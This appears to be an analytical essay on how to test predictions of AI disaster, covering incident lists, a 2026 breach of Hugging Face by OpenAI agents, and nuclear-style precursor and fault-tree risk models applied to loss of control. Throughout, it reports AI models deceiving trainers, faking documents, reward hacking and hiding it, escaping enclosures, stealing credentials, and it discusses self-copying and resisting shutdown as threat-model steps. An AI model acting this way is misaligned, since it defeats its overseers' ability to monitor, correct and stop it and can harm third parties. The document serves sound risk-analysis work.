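- An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models chose, or acted out choosing, to kill a person to avoid an update.
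- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions, in cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the list of incidents looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, including the one involving Hitler, who was a real person.

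Neither theory had ruled out any of these incidents beforehand. The appendix page was written after the events and cites no earlier prediction of them. The theory that an AI's preferences are nearly impossible to predict gave little basis for predicting that ChatGPT would become too flattering rather than too blunt. The "human drives" theory has the same problem. People sometimes flatter, cheat and blackmail, and sometimes do the opposite, so six cases of tactless honesty would have fitted the theory equally well.

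The list does count against a third theory, that it is easy to make AIs nice, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to AI companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a list had a 90% chance of appearing by the end of 2025 if AI has alien drives, 80% if it has human ones and 10% if niceness is easy. The Bayes factor for alien drives is then 9 against easy niceness but only about 1.1 against human drives. Yudkowsky and Soares are making the first comparison and their critics the second, so both can be right. The factor of 9 is open to dispute, though, because Barnett and colleagues stress that the behaviours are rare, and a version of the easy-niceness theory that allows one bad failure in every ten million conversations would also lead us to expect such a list.

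Cheating on tasks was also an old idea. A commenter on the essay cites a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal. They rewarded it for approaching the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and kept collecting the reward. Anyone who had read that literature could have predicted that coding models would cheat, whether or not they believed in alien drives.

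S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong, offers better candidates for alien behaviour. One version of ChatGPT became obsessed with spirals and encouraged users to post about them online, which is hard to describe as an ordinary human vice. S.K. also defends the example of Grok posing as Hitler. The instructions that reportedly triggered this told Grok only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and almost no human would respond to them that way. The example also answers one of Barnett and colleagues' objections, that models look alien mainly when given inputs designed to derail them, because an employee apparently wrote Grok's instructions as part of their normal work.

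The online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a second list that suits its argument better than the first. For example, GPT-5 wrote tortured prose that other models judged delightful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. The two theories might differ on a test based on the GPT-5 example. If training against AI judges gives models tastes that people don't share, human and AI ratings of a model's writing should diverge as that training continues, but they should stay close if models mostly pick up human tastes.

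Whether the drives are alien or human may matter less than either side supposes. Another commenter on the essay expected disaster from a single superintelligent human too, because that person's preferences would probably be selfish. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien drives might still refuse to seize power, but he thinks relying on that would be extremely dangerous. If either kind of drive could be dangerous, reading the six behaviours as human doesn't make them reassuring.

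### Claims without early signs

A disaster would confirm a prediction that one will come some day and refute the claim that none ever will, but years without a disaster cannot refute the first or confirm the second. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views, one commenter used this asymmetry to defend Barnett's description of predictions of AI disaster as "unfalsifiable".

The book itself, however, claims that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as quoted in the *IABIED Book Review*. One such system that left people alive would refute this, so the claim meets Popper's condition. But nobody would survive to record a confirmation, and either result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build the system.

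A defender of the pessimists argued in the same discussion that the optimists' view is just as hard to falsify. Until someone builds such a system, people who expect disaster and people who don't may predict the same events, in which case no observation favours either side. Untestability is therefore a good objection to near-certainty that everyone will die, but it doesn't support near-certainty that everyone will be fine.

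Some true predictions also have no early signs. A person infected with rabies usually feels well for weeks or months, and doctors have no test that detects the infection before symptoms begin. They still know that the disease will almost certainly kill an infected patient who isn't treated in time, but they know this from earlier patients, and there are no earlier cases of superintelligent AI to learn from. Another common example in these debates is a chess program that everyone can predict will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. That confidence also comes from past cases, because such programs have already beaten so many human players.

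Most claims about an end point also imply something about what will happen before it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it will be in the sky next week. If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is an exception, it needs some other kind of evidence. One reader of the essay thinks logical argument can supply it, because if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI could think of it too. That is a fair argument that such deception is possible, but logic alone can't establish whether training will produce systems that choose to deceive.

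Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the crucial attempt can't be repeated. Engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work the first time on a system that could. Good results from weak systems can't refute this argument. But it rests on a more general claim, that safety methods tend to stop working when a system becomes much more capable, and developers test a small version of that claim with every new model. If methods that worked on one model usually worked on a far more capable one, we would have some reason to expect them to work on a system that could kill everyone. The two sides disagree about how closely the move to such a system would resemble earlier increases in capability, and evidence from those increases can't fully settle that.

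### The July breach as a test

The research group Epoch AI published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Epoch AI concluded that the details would have been hard to predict, but that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led people to expect that leading models with their safeguards off could carry out such an attack. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over simulated company networks, in attacks that it estimated would take human experts several working days. In a test by Irregular, an organisation that evaluates hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

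According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents in July ran without the protections on OpenAI's public products, so the condition about safeguards held. The break-in therefore strongly confirmed the ability that the benchmarks had suggested, because models without it could not have broken in. But if the agents had never tried, that would have been little evidence that they lacked the ability.

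Predicting this also required tests of the newest models. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, so a forecaster who only extended that trend would have expected weaker attackers.

Epoch AI explicitly set aside why the agents chose to attack, and the earlier evidence on that was mixed. When the UK institute accidentally gave one model an impossible hacking task, the model tried to get into the system that ran the test. Astral Codex Ten describes a Claude Mythos model that, some months before the break-in, came across the answers to a test. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words showed the model thinking about how to cover its tracks. But OpenAI disclosed in July that earlier models had met the same weakness in their enclosure and given up, so someone judging by those models would have predicted restraint.

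In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls it an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected such an incident. She was in a good position to know, but the article cites no dated forecast, so readers can't tell how many developers expected it, how soon, or what else they expected that never happened.

There were written warnings about behaviour. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) mentions deception among the warning signs that researchers had already identified. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published in February by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has the most detailed list. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, and names seven indicators that people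 may be losing control of AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that the training didn't intend, and gradual drift in behaviour.

In August the think tank matched recent events to these indicators under a confident title. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) covers three sets of events:

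- In the Hugging Face break-in, it finds unauthorised acquisition of resources and pursuit of an unintended goal.
- Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the internet open, although the instructions said there was no access.
- During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused.

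The match with unauthorised acquisition of resources holds, because the February definition mentions gaining extra permissions and taking data. But the February report was not a forecast, since it gave no dates or probabilities and stated that all seven indicators had already appeared. The indicators are also broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count coding assistants that write insecure code as pursuing unintended goals. If each of the seven had an independent 30% chance of turning up in some published incident within a year, even with people in no danger of losing control, the chance of at least one match would be about 92%. In August the think tank did not report self-preservation or drift in any of the three cases, and its method does not count their absence as evidence against the February report.

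The think tank's warning scale has a similar weakness. It runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed, and the August analysis puts the summer's events at Level 2. Either isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same indicator are enough for Level 2. The February report already described such findings. Before the break-in, the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) also reported that some of these behaviours were appearing in products. So by the scale's definitions, the world seems to have reached Level 2 before July. One criterion for Level 3 is that two or more indicators occur in the same system, and the think tank found two in the Hugging Face case. The scale is useful for getting officials' attention, but its ratings are hard to prove wrong because the same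 events could count as Level 2 or Level 3.

| Source | Date | Capability or behaviour? | What kind of statement it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND | July 2025 | Both | Warning signs that researchers had already seen |
| Barnett and colleagues | November 2025 | Behaviour | Named reward hacking as a plausible future risk |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | February 2026 | Behaviour | Seven indicators to watch for, with no forecast |
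| Epoch AI | 22 July 2026 | Capability | A look back at earlier test results |
| Toner | 28 July 2026 | Both | A recollection of what developers had expected |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 6 August 2026 | Behaviour | Events matched to the February indicators |

The November 2025 entry is surprising because it comes from the essay in which Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's "alien drives" theory untestable. They also wrote there that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents, such as sycophancy and reward hacking. The July break-in grew out of an attempt to get a high score by forbidden means, so these critics had named the behaviour at least as clearly as anyone on this list, though they hadn't said that it would lead to an attack on another company. Both camps could comfortably have expected the break-in, so it is weak evidence for either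 view over the other.

### A prediction that could fail

Epoch AI's article contains one statement about the future. Epoch AI expects many more real attacks at least as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if this level of hacking ability becomes widely available. This would be testable only if someone specified how many attacks, by when, and who would judge their sophistication.

A claim about behaviour also needs to specify its conditions, and the summer's incidents suggest which ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, all of them happened with some safeguards off, no live monitoring and some route to the internet, and difficult tasks seem to have contributed. A rate means little without these conditions. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that total probably includes many runs in which Claude had no route to the internet. The following prediction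 is an invented example.

| Part of the prediction | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Type of system | The most capable agent that a named company releases in 2027 |
| Behaviour | It leaves its enclosure by a route that its instructions forbid |
| Conditions | An impossible task, an open route to a simulated internet, no live monitoring and no contact between runs |
| Date | An independent laboratory completes 200 runs by 30 June 2028 |
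| What is claimed | The agent does this in at least 10% of such runs |
| Result that counts against the claim | It does so in fewer than 15 of the 200 runs |

The prediction has about a 91% chance of passing if the true rate is 10%, but only about a 0.1% chance if the rate is 3%. A pass would multiply the odds of the 10% rate against the 3% rate by nearly 800, and a failure would divide them by about 11. By contrast, the prediction "AI agents will go on breaking out of enclosures" would come true even if only one agent in ten million did so.

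Even a clear pass wouldn't show that goal-directed training was responsible, because that would require comparison with a second agent trained differently. It also wouldn't settle the argument over alien drives, because Barnett and colleagues expect reward hacking too. To separate the two theories, the company could train the agent to stop and report when a task is impossible, then test it on new kinds of task. If developers get what they train for, break-outs should fall about as much on the new tasks as on the familiar ones. If training produces drives that only happen to coincide with good conduct, break-outs should fall much less on the new tasks. Both sides would have to write down how large a fall they expect before the experiment starts. If they wrote the same figure, the result could count against both theories but couldn't favour either.

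## Testing a threat model step by step before the harm occurs

Nobody can score a forecast that AI will permanently escape human control until it comes true or its deadline passes. But such an escape would take several steps, and some of them have already happened separately. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when no American power reactor of the standard water-cooled kind had melted down. They estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and later events tested their estimate.

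### Multiplying along a chain

If a harm requires four steps in order, its probability is

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × P(step 4 given steps 1, 2 and 3)

Each probability after the first applies only to cases that completed all the earlier steps. The table applies this formula to the runaway-agent threat model described earlier, using invented figures. The first figure is the chance that an agent gets out at a given company in a given year.

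| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | After one precursor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent gets out of its enclosure | 20% | 27% |
| It obtains passwords for outside computers | 10% | 18% |
| It copies itself onto them | 5% | 5% |
| It keeps running when its operators try to shut it down | 2% | 2% |
| All four steps | 1 in 50,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |

The last column assumes that an agent escaped and stole passwords, but its operators stopped it before it did more. Suppose the company's analysts had been as confident in their 20% estimate for an escape as if they had seen escapes in two years out of ten, and as confident in their 10% estimate for password theft as if they had seen one theft in ten escapes. After this incident, those estimates rise to three in 11 and two in 11. Their estimate of the overall risk rises to about 2.5 times its earlier value, although they have learned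 nothing about the last two steps.

If the agent had a clear opportunity to copy itself and didn't take it, the analysts have learned something about the third step too. If they had given their 5% estimate the same weight as seeing one case in 20, this new case would lower it to one in 21, and the overall figure would be about 1 in 21,000. Investigators should therefore record what an agent could have done next as well as what it did. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in completed the first two steps, but the break-in provides almost no evidence about the fourth.

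### When one step makes the next more likely

Analysts often have only an overall success rate for each step. Multiplying those rates can greatly underestimate the chance that an agent completes every step when the agents that complete one step are mostly those that can complete the rest. Suppose one agent in ten is a very good hacker and completes each of the four steps half the time, while the other nine complete each step 1% of the time. The average rate for each step is 5.9%, and multiplying four of these averages gives about 1 in 83,000, but the true chance of completing all four steps is about 1 in 160.

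For the same reason, a precursor can be evidence about steps it never reached. If a break-out shows that agents are better hackers than anyone thought, analysts should also raise their estimates for the later steps. Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. A break-out might set off an alarm that makes every later step harder, and multiplying overall rates would then exaggerate the risk.

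*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and the team's later analysis. It reports that most current AI risk models treat their quantities as independent, with little justification. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, since ten quantities form 45 pairs.

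American nuclear officials met this problem in the 1960s. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a contractor's estimate that the chance of a catastrophic accident was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. Officials attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause, as when two pumps fail together because someone maintained both incorrectly.

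### What the reactor estimate got right

By 1975 American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, counting all the paths to a meltdown that it identified. It combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one such system and works back to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on the parts even where nobody had seen the whole system fail.

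A review committee praised these methods in 1978 but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump had failed, the backup pumps didn't work, and a relief valve opened and failed to close, which let coolant escape. The instruments misled the operators, who shut off pumps that the core needed.

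The Three Mile Island accident vindicated part of the study. Engineers had worried most about large breaks in the cooling system, but the study found that small leaks mattered more than people had thought, and the accident involved a small leak. According to Bartel, the study also correctly predicted that the plant would contain severe damage to the core. The study did not identify an accident sequence in which operators turn off the pumps they need, but it had analysed a different design of reactor.

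The accident was harder to reconcile with the study's overall rate. About 50 reactors were operating in 1975, so the total by the time of the accident was probably around 400 reactor-years. The study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gives a 2% chance of at least one meltdown over that total, while a rate of 1 in 500 gives a 55% chance, so the Bayes factor is about 28 in favour of the higher rate. But the study had allowed that its accident probabilities might be five times too low, which would raise its rate to 1 in 4,000 and reduce the Bayes factor to about six.

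### Learning from accidents that stopped early

One accident was not enough to estimate a rate, but reactors had also had many partial failures. The 1978 committee had recommended analysing these the same way as full accidents, and the NRC started a programme to do so in the summer of 1979. As *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains, analysts took the steps that had occurred as given, then used an event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining steps would have followed. Ten events that each had a 1% chance of ending in core damage would together count as a tenth of an accident.

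Minarick and Kukielka published the first results in *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents* (1982). They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they considered significant. From these they estimated that severe core damage occurred between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure for core melts. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. Without it, the estimate would still have been at least 17 times the earlier figure, largely because of a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California and a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

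Many of the failure rates for individual steps were still within a factor of ten of those in the 1975 study. Both findings can be true because errors in the estimates for each step multiply. If each of three steps is four times as likely as analysts thought, the accident is 64 times as likely.

The new figure was very uncertain. According to the report's preface, it could be two or three times too low or as much as 100 times too high, and its difference from earlier estimates might well not be statistically significant. Severe core damage is also a broader category than a core melt. So the precursors did not confirm the 1975 rate or prove that it was wrong by any particular amount.

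In addition, the reactors covered by the estimate were already changing. Purple (1982) said in *Board Notification*, the letter that sent the report's summary to licensing boards, that modifications the NRC had required since the accidents should mitigate about 85% of the risk. Sattison gives a rate of 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1980 and 1981, about a fourteenth of the 2.3 for the previous period. But Sattison warns against reading the programme's reports as an overall trend, because the analysts kept changing their models and how they selected events.

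### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the reader should put the total at about 1,000 times the report's figure. Refining the calculation wouldn't help unless it also made a flaw less likely.

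The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put the chance of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

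If an estimate is moderate, an unknown flaw in the argument for it could just as easily mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher. But almost any other value is higher than an estimate close to zero and lower than one close to 100%. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of the disaster if it is, should settle on about 81%. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

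*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, so this argument changes most of them very little. If an estimate is 10%, a one in ten chance that the true figure is 5% lowers it only to 9.5%. The argument matters much more for a developer that claims a very low risk. If the 1 in 50,000 estimate in the first table has a 10% chance of coming from a flawed model, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 8,500, with about 85% of it coming from the possibility that the model is wrong.

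One remedy is to add a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, which makes it less likely that both fail. Another is for the risk model to also give probabilities for smaller, more common disasters, which people can compare with what happens.

### How AI risk models fill in their steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure of this kind and tried it on cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, how many attacks each attempts in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They begin with attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how much AI changes each figure. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, small changes can have a large combined effect. If AI made each of four steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the number of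 successful attacks would rise about fivefold.

| Part of the model | Usual source | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks without AI | Incident records | Reports of damage vary widely, and attacks without AI are becoming harder to identify |
| What the AI system can do | Benchmarks and other laboratory tests | They show that an ability exists, not how often people would use it |
| How much that ability helps at each step | Expert judgement | Few experts know both AI and the field in question |
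| How the steps depend on one another | An assumption of independence | Modellers rarely justify it |

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concentrates on the third row. As *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the method, researchers show cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model can solve, then ask how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete a particular step. The probability in the risk model is therefore the experts' opinion of what the measured benchmark score means.

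Other studies combine evidence in different ways. Rodriguez and colleagues chose typical attacks from records of more than 12,000 incidents and had experts identify the steps that consume at least a tenth of an attack's resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. For bioterrorism, Righetti combined historical studies, expert estimates and forecasts. Perrier filled gaps with "lookalike" figures from other fields, which again raises the problem of choosing a reference class.

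Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also ask language models to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues think this is worth investigating but circular, because the models are built like the systems whose risks they are estimating. A capable model might even have an incentive to give a misleading answer. Comparing model estimates with human ones is only a limited check, because groups of human experts also disagree.

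The models are weakest on loss of control. Cybersecurity has a standard catalogue of attackers' steps, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for AI systems that escape their operators, and there are no past cases to learn from. In the four-step example, incidents can inform the first two probabilities, and developers could measure the third in a sealed test environment. The fourth depends almost entirely on judgement, because such a test could show whether an agent resists shutdown inside the environment, but not whether it would do the same, and succeed, outside.

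Precursors would help test the earlier steps, but records of them in AI are poor. The NRC could start its programme quickly because it had inspectors at the plants and the law already required operators to report partial failures. In AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and Gomez and colleagues note that reporting laws mostly apply only after harm is confirmed.

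A numerical model can be tested even if its inputs are weak. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If recorded damage doesn't rise, something in the model needs review. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. A model can also get the total right by accident, for example by predicting twice as many attacks as occur and half their actual chance of success, so reviewers should compare each step with the record wherever they can.

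### Paths that nobody listed

The most obvious objection is that analysts can add up only the paths they have thought of. The NRC's 1975 study said there was "no way of proving" it had considered every accident, but concluded that a missing one was unlikely to change the overall risk much. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the 1978 review committee, said about 40 years later that the study had captured all the important accident sequences. Yet the committee had criticised the study's treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error, and operators' mistakes were central to the Three Mile Island accident.

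Reactor engineers could also work backwards from melting fuel and ask what might cause it, because a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. AI researchers have no single event like this to start from, because AI systems can do harm in many unrelated ways. The method used to list those ways can also leave some out. Murray and colleagues, for example, build their scenarios by combining attackers, targets and methods of attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) objects to the term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks don't clearly involve one.

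Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may in effect give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is enough to compare two safeguards but not to show that a system is safe. The result is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed paths aren't too high, and nobody has checked most of those estimates against outcomes.

Working backwards from the harm can still help with some AI risks. No matter how a system escaped, it could keep running against its operators' wishes only on computers that nobody had switched off. Developers and cloud companies can look for unauthorised copies of a model without foreseeing every way one might escape.

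Precursors can also reveal what a list has missed. Sattison says that if noteworthy events don't fit anywhere in a risk model, the model may be inadequate. For 1990, the NRC's analysts identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyse or had too little information about. A threat model that assumed a single agent acting alone would not have accounted for the message board in the Hugging Face break-in.

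Investigators can roughly estimate the size of the gap with a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If they sort 40 independent precursors by the path each was following, and eight of them each followed a path that no other did, the chance that the next one will follow a new path is about 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. This estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new path would be, and it assumes that future precursors will resemble past ones, which could stop being true with a much more capable model. An independent body could check the estimate by publishing its list of paths each January and counting how many of that year's precursors fit none of them.
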